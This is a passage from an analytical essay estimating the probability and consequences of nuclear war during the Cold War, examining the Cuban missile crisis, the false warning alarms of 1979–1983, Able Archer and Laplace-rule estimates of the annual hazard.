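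Famine was likely after a war of that size. A 1985 study for the American government assumed that the two sides would explode about 25,000 weapons, nearly six times as many as in Xia's largest case. Even if the fires lifted only a tenth of the soot assumed in that case, the total would be 15 million tonnes, more than the roughly 11 million that could starve a tenth of humanity if trade stopped. A sceptic would have to believe that even less soot would rise, or that countries would keep sharing food after losing their largest cities.

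The chance that a nuclear war becomes a global catastrophe depends on the chance that the first explosion leads to a full-scale war and the chance that such a war kills a tenth of humanity. The first can't be calculated from past cases, because no country has ever used nuclear weapons against an opponent that could retaliate with its own. A plausible central guess is 50%. For the second, the evidence supports roughly 60% in 1962 and 80% in 1983. Multiplying the two chances gives 30% for a war in 1962 and 40% for one in 1983. These are judgments, and a reasonable person could put either result anywhere between about 10% and 70%.

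### Extinction

The evidence does not support extinction as a likely result in either year. Even in Xia's worst case, about a billion people would still be alive and have food after two years. Australia, for example, could probably keep growing enough wheat for its own population, although many refugees might arrive.

Fallout would not have killed everyone either, though it does in Nevil Shute's 1957 novel *On the Beach*. Its radiation drops roughly tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so after two days it is about a hundredth of its level at one hour, and after two weeks about a thousandth. Much of the southern hemisphere would have received little fallout. Toon's lecture announcement compares nuclear winter with the asteroid impact that wiped out about 75% of known species 66 million years ago, but calls the impact more extreme. Some doubt remains because most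 climate simulations stop after 15 to 20 years, and nobody knows how well small groups of survivors would manage after that.

Physicists had already considered a faster route to extinction in 1942, when Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that reaction released enough heat to keep itself going, it would spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everything on Earth. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was practically impossible, and Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in detail in a 1946 report. They found that, whatever the temperature, the air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it, so any reaction would die out. Governments have since exploded more than 500 nuclear devices in the atmosphere, including a Soviet one of about 50 megatons in 1961.

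This was a speculative risk in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Physicists could rule it out because it depended on a few quantities they could measure or bound. The death toll from nuclear winter depends on how cities burn and whether countries keep trading food, so a similar calculation can't settle it.

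## The Cuban missile crisis

The United States and the Soviet Union probably came closest to starting a nuclear war in October 1962, during a confrontation over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The crisis is the leading case of a near-launch in which the danger came from what leaders, captains and pilots might choose to do, rather than from a false warning of attack.

### The events of October 1962

In the spring of 1962, American nuclear missiles became operational in Turkey, which bordered the Soviet Union. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to put similar missiles in Cuba, where the United States had tried to overthrow Fidel Castro the year before. President John F. Kennedy learned of the launch sites on 16 October. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) recounts that Kennedy compared the move to putting American missiles in Turkey, and that an adviser had to remind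 him he had done that.

Kennedy and nearly all his advisers at first favoured bombing the sites and then invading. He chose a naval blockade instead, called it a quarantine, and announced it on television on 22 October. Soviet ships bringing more missiles turned back, but work in Cuba continued, and by Saturday 27 October the Soviet missile division there could fire from all 24 of its launchers. The Pentagon prepared an air strike and an invasion. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, later wrote that the expectation that day was "a military confrontation by Tuesday", according to The New York Review of Books.

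On Sunday 28 October, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, according to Bunk, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove the American missiles from Turkey.

### The submarine B-59

The Soviet navy had also sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The Americans were hunting the submarines but did not know about the nuclear torpedoes. On 24 October Washington told the Soviet foreign ministry that American ships would drop small explosive charges as a signal to surface. The Soviet captains later said they never got the message, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group at George Washington University that collects declassified records. American destroyers tracked the submarine B-59, dropped practice depth charges, and saw it surface on the evening of 27 October, according to their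 logs.

The logs don't record what happened inside the submarine, so historians rely on a few Soviet officers who spoke publicly more than thirty years later. The best-known account is by Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board, and appears in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. According to Orlov, the batteries were almost flat, the engine compartment had reached 60°C, and men were fainting in the stale air. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. After about four hours of explosions, he shouted that war might already have started and ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. He then calmed down, consulted two other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

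Arkhipov himself described a different moment of danger in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, a talk he gave in 1997. He recalled that after B-59 surfaced, an American aircraft flew low over it, blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights and fired its cannon past the boat. He said that a commander might have dived on instinct, and that once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at it or beside it. He did not say that Savitsky had given any such order, and he did not mention his own part.

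Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, supplied the missing details in a 2012 interview that the National Security Archive (2022) describes. By his account, Savitsky did call for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway down. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the torpedo officer. However, Ketov had not been on board, and by 1997 Arkhipov was the only surviving eyewitness to what happened on the tower.

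The historian Serhii Plokhy used accounts from two more B-59 officers. According to Peace News, both remembered Savitsky ordering the torpedo prepared and then changing his mind before surfacing. He may therefore have moved to use the torpedo twice, once under water and once on the tower.

In the popular version, three officers had to agree to a launch and Arkhipov alone refused. National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* tells the story this way but warns that the details are controversial. Neither Orlov nor Ketov mentions a vote in his recollections. The evidence supports only that Savitsky probably ordered the torpedo made ready and that Arkhipov probably helped to calm him. The captains' own report of December 1962 mentions no incident on B-59, but this is weak evidence against the story, since officers who had nearly fired a nuclear weapon without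 orders had good reason not to report it.

The torpedo was not fully ready for combat, and one officer held the only keys, according to The Maritime Executive. For it to explode, he would have had to obey, the crew would have had to load and fire it, and it would have had to work. Spoken instructions reportedly allowed the captains to use it if an American attack holed the hull, which hadn't happened. If the torpedo had sunk an American ship anyway, Kennedy would have had to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack that had killed sailors but no civilians.

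Sergey Radchenko, a historian of Soviet foreign policy, argues in *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Engelsberg Ideas) that the story about Savitsky rests on contradictory oral history. He agrees with another historian that the chance of nuclear war from Savitsky's actions was "exceedingly small". However, Savranskaya (2005) concluded in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* that broken equipment and bad communications might have led Soviet captains to consider using nuclear torpedoes more than once.

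### Two spy planes

Around midday on 27 October, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Four days earlier, Kennedy and his advisers had agreed that if this happened they would attack the missile battery responsible. Kennedy did not order the attack, which infuriated the military. Hellman suggests that Kennedy did not want to kill Soviet soldiers and so force Khrushchev to retaliate. The evidence for these decisions is good, because Kennedy was secretly taping the meetings.

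Anderson's death could have led to nuclear war only if Kennedy had ordered the strike, Khrushchev had retaliated, and the fighting had then spread, most likely through an American invasion of Cuba.

At almost the same time, another U-2 strayed over Siberia. Captain Charles Maultsby had flown from Alaska towards the North Pole to collect fallout from Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights kept him from steering by the stars, and at about noon Washington time he crossed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off from two bases to intercept him. The Alaskan air defence command sent two F-102 fighters to bring him home. Because of the crisis, they were carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles. Hellman quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's judgment that the decision to use one was "effectively in the hands of a pilot flying over Alaska".

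The National Security Archive (2008) has published contemporary charts and memos that establish Maultsby's route and much of the timetable. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, learned at 1.41 p.m. that the plane was missing, more than an hour and a half after it had entered Soviet airspace. Later memories are less reliable. An Air Force general recalled in 1975 that McNamara had run out of a meeting yelling that the president must get on the hotline to Moscow, but the two governments only set up a hotline after the crisis.

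The Soviet fighters never reached Maultsby or the F-102s, and Maultsby glided back to Alaska without fuel. For the encounter to cause a nuclear war, the fighters would have had to catch up, an American pilot would have had to choose to fire a nuclear missile, and Soviet leaders would have had to treat the explosion as the start of a war. Khrushchev described another way war could have started when he wrote to Kennedy the next day that his forces could easily have taken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step". He had some reason to stress the danger in a letter that settled a crisis, but it was reasonable to fear a bomber over Siberia that weekend.

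### The warheads that American planners missed

Besides the long-range missiles, Soviet forces in Cuba had 98 tactical nuclear warheads, which are designed for use on or near a battlefield. According to the National Security Archive (2013), 80 were for cruise missiles with a range of 180 kilometres, 12 for short-range rockets and 6 for bombers. American analysts photographed a rocket launcher but discounted the possibility that it had nuclear warheads, and they mistook the cruise missiles for a conventional coastal defence weapon. Soviet forces could have used the cruise missiles to destroy the American naval base at Guantánamo. McNamara learned about the tactical warheads at a conference in Havana in 1992.

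The number of warheads is well documented, but historians disagree about who could have ordered their use. On 8 September 1962, the Soviet defence ministry drafted an order letting the commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, use them against an American attack if he could not reach Moscow. The defence minister never signed it. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the operation, said in 1992 that commanders had received the same permission orally before they left. On 22 October, Moscow told Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion without using the nuclear warheads, and on 27 October it categorically forbade him to use them without its orders.

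The Archive's editors treat the ban of 27 October as indirect evidence for Gribkov's account, since Moscow would hardly have worried so much about officers who thought they had no permission to use the warheads. They conclude that Soviet troops would very probably have used them against a landing. Radchenko argues instead that Moscow kept repeating the ban because the Soviet armed forces had never run an operation like this one and had no settled procedures. He thinks Pliyev probably never had the authority to use the warheads.

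Both explanations fit the cables, but by 27 October it mattered less which was right, because the ban was in force whatever Pliyev had been told in September. It was still uncertain whether officers would obey it if American forces bombed them. The warheads were stored apart from the launchers and would have taken time to fetch, but the officers could physically fire them without codes from Moscow. Nikolai Beloborodov, the officer in charge of the warheads, later described using them as "the beginning of the end", according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). That suggests some restraint, though a retired general had good reason to present himself as careful.

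An invasion was the most dangerous possibility in the crisis. On 28 October, Kennedy's military chiefs were still recommending air strikes followed by an invasion, without knowing that Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons.

### What the participants thought the odds were

Hellman collected the views of four Americans who took part in the decisions:

| Participant | View of the risk |
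|---|---|
| President Kennedy | "Somewhere between one out of three and even" |
| McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser | 1 in 100 |
| Douglas Dillon, treasury secretary | No real risk of a nuclear exchange |
| Robert McNamara, defence secretary | Feared he might not live to see another Saturday night |

Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen recorded the president's odds in a biography published in 1965. Hellman quotes them as the odds of *war*. Other writers often present them as the odds of nuclear war, as the Belfer Center's *Plokhy's New Cuban Missile Crisis Book Offers Glimpse Into the Minds* does, but a war over Cuba could have started with conventional weapons and might have ended without becoming nuclear. The Harvard Gazette (2007) attributes the same range to historians. A reader who sees this range in several places could easily mistake one president's remark for several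 independent estimates.

The participants also made their estimates before the most alarming evidence emerged. Nobody on the American side knew about the nuclear torpedoes or the tactical warheads. Largely for this reason, Hellman puts the risk of a full-scale nuclear war above 10% and doubts that humanity would survive ten crises like it. If the risk were exactly 10% each time, the chance of surviving all ten would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. Plokhy, in *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think*, also attributes the outcome mostly to luck.

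Historians who favour lower estimates tend to focus on the leaders. Radchenko finds no sign in the surviving Soviet records that Moscow intended a nuclear strike from Cuba. When Castro suggested one at the height of the crisis, Khrushchev was horrified. Khrushchev had lost a son in the Second World War, Kennedy had fought in it, and each made concessions when the other needed a way out. Sorensen also credited Kennedy's statecraft for the peaceful ending, according to the Harvard Gazette.

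The two camps are partly talking about different people. Khrushchev and Kennedy could both have been determined to avoid a nuclear war while a captain out of radio contact came close to starting one. The leaders' caution is a good reason to reject a 50% chance of nuclear war, but a much weaker reason to reject 5% or 10%.

Radchenko objects to all such figures because nobody can put a number on something that did not happen. No record can confirm an estimate like this, but anyone who uses history to estimate the risk from a technology has to give the crisis some weight, because leaving it out gives it a weight of zero.

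### One near-launch or several

A forecaster could count October 1962 as one near-launch or as four, one for each danger described above. Four is too many, because two of the dangers belong to the same route to nuclear war. The main danger from Anderson's death was that it might lead to an invasion, and the tactical warheads were a condition that made an invasion more dangerous, not an incident. The three routes are therefore an invasion, B-59 and the Arctic flight.

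If there was a 15% chance that Kennedy would have ordered an invasion and a 40% chance that Soviet troops would have answered it with nuclear weapons, the chance of nuclear use by that route was 6%. I would put the chance of a nuclear torpedo from B-59 at 2%, given how many steps remained, and the chance of nuclear use arising from the Arctic flight at 1%. These are rough judgments, and someone who trusts Gribkov more than Radchenko would raise the estimate for the invasion route.

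The routes were not independent, because they had a common cause and a disaster on one could have set off another. Kennedy, for example, would have been far more likely to invade after losing a ship to a nuclear torpedo. But this makes little difference to the total, provided that each figure already allows for the other routes. If no two of the disasters could happen together, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion is 6 + 2 + 1 = 9%. If the two less likely disasters could happen only alongside the most likely one, it is 6%. Any other relationship between them gives a result between 6% and 9%.

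The 6% to 9% risk covers any use of a nuclear weapon. If a first explosion had a 50% chance of leading to a full-scale war, as guessed earlier, the chance of such a war was about 3% to 5%, less than half of Hellman's minimum. Hellman thinks the submarines alone justify more than 10%, but that is hard to accept because so much still had to go wrong on B-59.

In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) used a different method to compare two ways of counting. He averaged Kennedy's odds with Bundy's to get 21.3% for the crisis, and assumed that all the other Cold War crises together carried the same risk. He then adjusted for what did not happen. If a nuclear war could begin only after one large military act, such as an invasion of Cuba, the absence of any such act lowers the combined risk to 14.3%. If the danger lay in many small provocations, such as the blockade and the pursuit of submarines,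 the combined risk is 19.7%, because the provocations did happen and only the war did not. The two results differ by about five percentage points, far less than the gap between Kennedy's odds and Bundy's.

The number of near-launches matters much more to someone who counts them and gives each the same risk. Three near-launches at 9% each would give a combined risk of 1 − 0.91^3, or 25%, but the 9% already covers all three. The count would also mislead anyone estimating how often such dangers arise. When the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 deep inside its territory in May 1960, the incident ruined a summit meeting but did not lead to preparations for war. Maultsby's mistake was so dangerous mainly because it happened during a crisis, and another lost pilot would pose the same danger only during another crisis.

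Treating the incidents as separate can also overstate how safe people were. The same two leaders, with the same fear of war, were in charge throughout, so the three escapes are not three independent signs that the safeguards worked. A different president might have ordered the invasion and also responded more harshly to a lost ship.

October 1962 should therefore count as one near-launch, with a risk that combines all three routes. The Berlin crisis of 1961, when Soviet and American tanks faced each other, and the Middle East war of 1973 can count as separate, smaller entries. Hellman reports that none of the experts he consulted thought any other Cold War incident was as dangerous as the Cuban crisis.

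## False alarms of nuclear attack, 1979 to 1983

The danger of a false alarm is that a government will believe a mistaken warning of attack and fire back, whereas the danger in the Cuban missile crisis was what people might decide to do. American warning centres had serious false alarms in November 1979 and June 1980. The Soviet Union had one in September 1983, a few weeks before a NATO exercise that may also have frightened Soviet leaders.

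### Launch on warning

False alarms are most dangerous under a policy called launch on warning, in which a government is prepared to fire its missiles before any enemy warhead has landed. Unlike bombers, missiles cannot be recalled if the warning turns out to be false. Land-based missiles stood in fixed silos, so each superpower could hope to destroy many of the other's in a surprise attack. But a missile took about 30 minutes to fly between the two countries, and a government that detected the launch could use that time to fire its own. Missiles from submarines near the coast would arrive much sooner.

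The United States added this option to its war plan in the late 1970s under the name "launch under attack", according to the National Security Archive. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, supported it because Soviet leaders would have less reason to attack silos that might be empty when their warheads arrived. William Odom, a military adviser in the White House, wanted to cancel it. He argued in the autumn of 1979 that the warning systems were "just not good enough", and that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. President Reagan later decided to leave Soviet planners unsure whether he would launch on warning, but not to rely on doing so.

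Much less is known about Soviet policy. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, has argued that launch on warning became central to it as Soviet warning systems improved.

An alarm did not automatically lead to a launch in either country. An American president could wait for proof of an attack, since many of the country's submarines would survive one. But a president who wanted to launch the land-based missiles before they were destroyed had only a few minutes to decide.

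### Routine alarms

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) collected data from satellites that detected the heat of rocket engines and from radars that tracked missiles in flight. The two kinds of sensor work differently, so the same natural event is unlikely to cause false readings in both. NORAD passed its findings to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

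Officers discussed doubtful signals in conference calls at three levels of seriousness. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators, counted the calls over 18 months:

| Conference | Who took part | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
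| Threat assessment | Senior officers as well | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior leaders, including the president | 0 | 0 |

Duty officers were thus considering a possible threat to North America about every four days, but only four cases went to a threat assessment. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists a fifth, on 6 June 1980. The senators' count of four is probably right, because a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), puts the incident below the level of a threat assessment.

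Some writers give a much more alarming figure. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010), for example, counts 1,152 false alarms of nuclear attack between 1977 and 1984, or 144 a year. That is about the number one would expect from the display conferences on possible threats. Most were brief checks on an ambiguous signal, so they should not be counted as 1,152 near-launches.

Even a minor case could be frightening. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon brought Odom into a threat assessment after a West Coast radar reported "with high confidence" that a missile from a submarine would land off Oregon. In a memo written the same day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom 1979), he described wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". No second radar confirmed the report, and the object turned out to be part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Odom wrote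 that he received such calls two or three times a year.

### 9 November 1979: a test that looked like an attack

Five weeks later, screens at NORAD and the other command centres showed a simulated Soviet attack as a real one. Brown explained what had happened in a secret memo to Carter, which is filed with two White House cover notes as *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979).

NORAD had been testing software on the computers it used for live warnings, and data from a test scenario got into the warning display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD's investigators could not reproduce the failure in four months. In a letter the Archive published, their commander left open whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault.

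According to Brown, NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that operators saw the pattern they would expect from an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missile silos, which the test was meant to simulate.

Officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command could check the warning because some sensors sent data to them directly. Within a minute they noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after it began. A later summary by the National Security Archive makes this less certain. It puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400 and reports that after eight minutes NORAD concluded an attack was under way. But NORAD's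 officers told Senator Hart that they had thought an error very likely almost from the start. Both they and Brown had good reason to make the response look competent.

Ten fighter aircraft took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces went on higher alert. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown's detailed account from the time is better evidence.

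The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that nobody had told Carter or Brown during the alarm. In his memo *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the concern was reasonable and was disturbed by American "complacency" about false alarms.

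### June 1980: a 46-cent chip

NORAD checked its lines to the other centres by constantly sending them messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980 a 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled these messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

At 2.26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed many more. Officers there telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. NORAD's staff could not see the false numbers because they had no display of what their computers were sending out. The duty controller at Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The screen soon cleared and the crews switched the engines off, but more false missiles then appeared at Strategic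 Air Command and at the Pentagon.

Hart and Goldwater found that the officers recognised the error within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different centres were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But under standing procedures, the conference also caused the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off. The plane left after NORAD had confirmed the alarm was false, and stayed up for several hours. A NORAD officer's timeline (Budura 1980, *3/6 June False Indications*) shows the whole episode lasting about half an hour.

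Three days later, NORAD set up its computers the same way to find the fault, and false warnings went out again. Some bomber crews started their engines a second time. Engineers traced the problem to the chip, but Brown later wrote to Carter that they could not make it fail again, a sentence Carter marked with an exclamation mark.

One of the best-known stories about false alarms probably dates from 3 June 1980. In his memoirs Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when Odom called a third time and said other systems had detected nothing. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which would date the alarm to November 1979, and the National Security Archive's 2012 account uses that date. Kimball gives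 the June date, which fits better because the November alarm began at about 10.50 a.m. in Washington and a chip turning zeros into 2s could easily produce 2,200. Gates heard the story second-hand, so its details are uncertain, but if he was right, the alarm came closer to reaching the president than the senators' report suggests.

### 26 September 1983: the Soviet satellite alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's new warning satellites, south of Moscow. The system reported one missile launched from the United States and then four more. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes how a siren sounded, a red screen flashed the words "launch" and "missile strike", and the computer rated its confidence in the warning as "highest".

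The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of rocket engines. They viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, and that night the satellite, the clouds and the sun happened to line up. Unlike the American alarms of November and June, this was an error in the sensor itself, so Petrov could not detect it by checking the satellite's raw signal.

Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that an American first strike would have used far more than five missiles and that he did not fully trust the new system. By his account, he decided within about five minutes and was only about half sure. Soviet ground radars could not have detected real missiles until several minutes later. They picked up nothing, which confirmed his judgment.

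The evidence is poorer than for the American cases. It comes mainly from interviews with Petrov and from his commander, Yuri Votintsev, who spoke publicly only after the Cold War. No published Soviet document shows how far the warning went beyond Petrov, and there is no good evidence that nuclear forces moved. Petrov probably made a dangerous situation safer, since a more obedient officer might have passed on the warning as real. But the popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war is right only if his superiors would have believed five missiles were a first strike and the country's leaders would not have waited for radar confirmation.

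### The steps that remained

For any of the American alarms to cause a launch, several more things had to happen:

1. NORAD's commander had to judge the threat real, although the sensors had detected nothing.
2. Officers had to convene a missile attack conference and reach the president.
3. The president had to decide to fire before any warhead exploded.
4. Officers had to send a valid launch order, and the crews had to obey it.

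Starting a bomber's engines protected the aircraft from being destroyed on the ground and was not one of these steps. The crews needed a separate order to attack. Hart and Goldwater therefore called the engine starts prudent and denied that the United States had been close to nuclear war.

| Alarm | Highest level known to have considered it | Main evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Threat assessment conference | Satellites and radars detected nothing |
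| 3 June 1980 | Threat assessment conference, and perhaps Brzezinski | The same, and the numbers made no sense |
| 6 June 1980 | Missile display conference | The same as on 3 June |
| 26 September 1983 | Petrov and his superiors | Too few missiles, and later no sign on radar |

The Soviet alarm needed a similar chain of decisions. It may have been the most dangerous of the four because for several minutes no other sensor could show that it was false, although nobody is known to have reported it to the country's leaders. It also came at a worse time, three weeks after Soviet fighters shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. In June the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had warned an American visitor that the two countries were moving towards nuclear war through "miscalculation", according to the National Security Archive.

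### Able Archer

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which commanders practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The fear was that Soviet leaders would think the exercise was cover for a real attack and strike first. No sensor raised an alarm this time.

The military reaction is fairly well documented. Jones and Hoffman report in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* that Soviet commanders put fighter-bombers loaded with nuclear bombs on 24-hour alert in East Germany. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer in Europe, noticed unusual Soviet activity and advised against raising the alert level of Western forces in response. If he had advised raising it, each side might have mistaken the other's precautions for preparations to attack.

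The Soviet leaders' beliefs are harder to establish. An American intelligence estimate in 1984 concluded that they did not see a real danger of imminent war. In 1990 an advisory board to the president disagreed, writing that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger", as quoted in the National Security Archive's *Able Archer and Soviet War Scare, 1983* (2015). The board interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*. These officials could describe what Soviet forces had done, but had only indirect knowledge of what the leadership thought.

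Soviet documents have since given some support to the board. The National Security Archive (2018) published a 1981 speech in which Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that their main task was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. The Archive also found warnings about NATO exercises at the level of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, and concluded that senior officials feared a first strike "to varying degrees". The historian Simon Miles, however, argued in 2020 that the war scare is largely a myth and that Soviet intelligence understood Able Archer was an exercise.

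These accounts can be reconciled. A general who thought the exercise had a 2% chance of being a cover for an attack might well have armed some aircraft, just as American officers started bomber engines on a warning they already doubted. The alert therefore shows that Soviet commanders took the possibility of an attack seriously, but not that they expected war or were about to start one. Able Archer belongs among the near-launches, though how close it came is less certain than for the Cuban missile crisis.

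### Sagan's argument and the reply

Scott Sagan used the American alarms as evidence in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which built on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts affect one another in unforeseen ways and whose failures spread too quickly for people to step in. Adding safeguards may not help, because each one makes the system more complicated. The opposing school, high reliability theory, holds that organisations can run dangerous technology very safely if they put safety first, train people well and install backups.

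Sagan also argued that organisations are bad at learning from their mistakes. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, defence officials blamed the false alarms on a cheap chip or a careless individual and persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof, when the alarms came from deeper problems in its design.

The official inquiries contain good evidence for this view. The message that spread the false warnings in June 1980 was itself a safety measure, meant to show that the lines were working. A conference called to end the alarm led to a command plane taking off, and the search for the fault set off another alarm. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the November 1979 alarm, but was refused for lack of money. After that alarm, the government spent $16 million on a separate test centre, according to GAO.

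Brown drew the opposite lesson from the same events. He told Carter that in November 1979 "the systems worked as designed", because independent sensors exposed the error and people overruled the computer. Hart and Goldwater similarly concluded after June 1980 that "the total system worked properly". The record supports them. Of 147 possible threats in 18 months, only four went to a threat assessment and none led to a missile attack conference. NORAD also fixed the faults it found, changing the format of the test message and giving its staff a display of what they were sending. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with sensor data before alerting bomber crews.

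Sagan is right that complicated warning systems will keep producing false alarms, and Brown accepted this and told Carter to expect another. They disagree about whether the remaining checks would work. The strongest reason for doubt is that the checks can fail together. On 15 March 1980, for example, Soviet submarines fired four missiles in training, and one missile's possible path included part of the United States. If the chip had failed that night, the sensors would have shown real missiles while the screens showed hundreds of them. The officers would probably still have noticed the difference, but they would have lost their simplest evidence that nothing was happening.

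A political crisis would weaken the human check as well. The officers of 1979 and 1980 had dealt with many harmless signals and had no reason to expect an attack, so they naturally suspected the computer. During a crisis, the same officers might find an attack much easier to believe, and a president might feel less able to wait. False warnings occurred during the Cuban missile crisis, some involving NORAD, and none led to a launch. This is some evidence that the checks can work under pressure, although the United States had not yet made launch under attack part of its war plan.

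## From near-launches to a probability of nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so anyone estimating how likely a nuclear war was during the Cold War has to work from incidents that stopped short of one. The simplest method treats each incident as a trial. Suppose there were *k* near-launches in the 42 years from 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, to 1991, when it broke up. None led to war, so Laplace's rule puts the chance of war per incident at 1/(*k* + 2). Incidents happened *k*/42 times a year on average. Multiplying the two gives the annual hazard, the chance that a war starts in a given year if none has started before:

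annual hazard ≈ (*k*/42) × 1/(*k* + 2)

| Near-launches (*k*) | Chance of war per incident | Annual hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.7% | 1.6% |
| 13 | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| 41 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 60 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 1,152 | 0.09% | 2.4% |

Counting 60 incidents instead of 13 hardly changes the annual hazard. The higher count makes incidents look more common, but it also makes each one look less dangerous, since none led to war. Even adding the 1,152 brief checks on ambiguous signals that some writers call false alarms would raise the result only to 2.4%. A forecaster who ignored near-launches and applied Laplace's rule to the 42 years without war would get 1/44, or 2.3%. The choice of prior matters far more than the number of incidents, since the Jeffreys prior cuts the results by about half, to 1.1% for 13 incidents and 1.2% for 60.

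Published lists of these incidents vary widely in length. In 2014 Chatham House, a research institute in London, published 13 cases of near use between 1962 and 2002, compiled by Patricia Lewis, Benoît Pelopidas and two colleagues. Ten of them happened before 1992. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents between 1945 and 2018, 41 of them between 1949 and 1991. It sorts the incidents into 14 scenarios. In six of these a government knowingly strikes first, and in the other eight it wrongly believes that a nuclear attack on it has already begun. The paper does not calculate a probability, because how close each incident came to nuclear war is "a matter of subtle historical interpretation" on which experts disagree.

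The entries on the longer list vary widely. In October 1962 a bear set off an intruder alarm at a base in Duluth, Minnesota. This triggered the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, and nuclear-armed aircraft headed for the runway. In 1990 the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, commissioned a study of using nuclear weapons against the Iraqi army, apparently out of curiosity. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–1955, by contrast, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended using nuclear weapons if Chinese attacks got worse, and President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use small ones "just exactly as you would use a bullet".

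Some incidents on the list came close to an explosion but not to a war. In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. According to Baum and colleagues, only one of the six safety devices on one bomb still worked. An explosion would have been a terrible accident, but it would have started a war only if American leaders had blamed the Soviet Union. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* also cites Goldsboro and notes that some close calls were closer than others. Hellman estimates that the worst month of 1962 probably accounted for more than 10% of the total risk in 66 years of nuclear deterrence. Giving every incident the same chance of war ignores these differences, so a longer list is of little use to a forecaster without separate evidence of how close each incident came to war.

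### Models that break a war into steps

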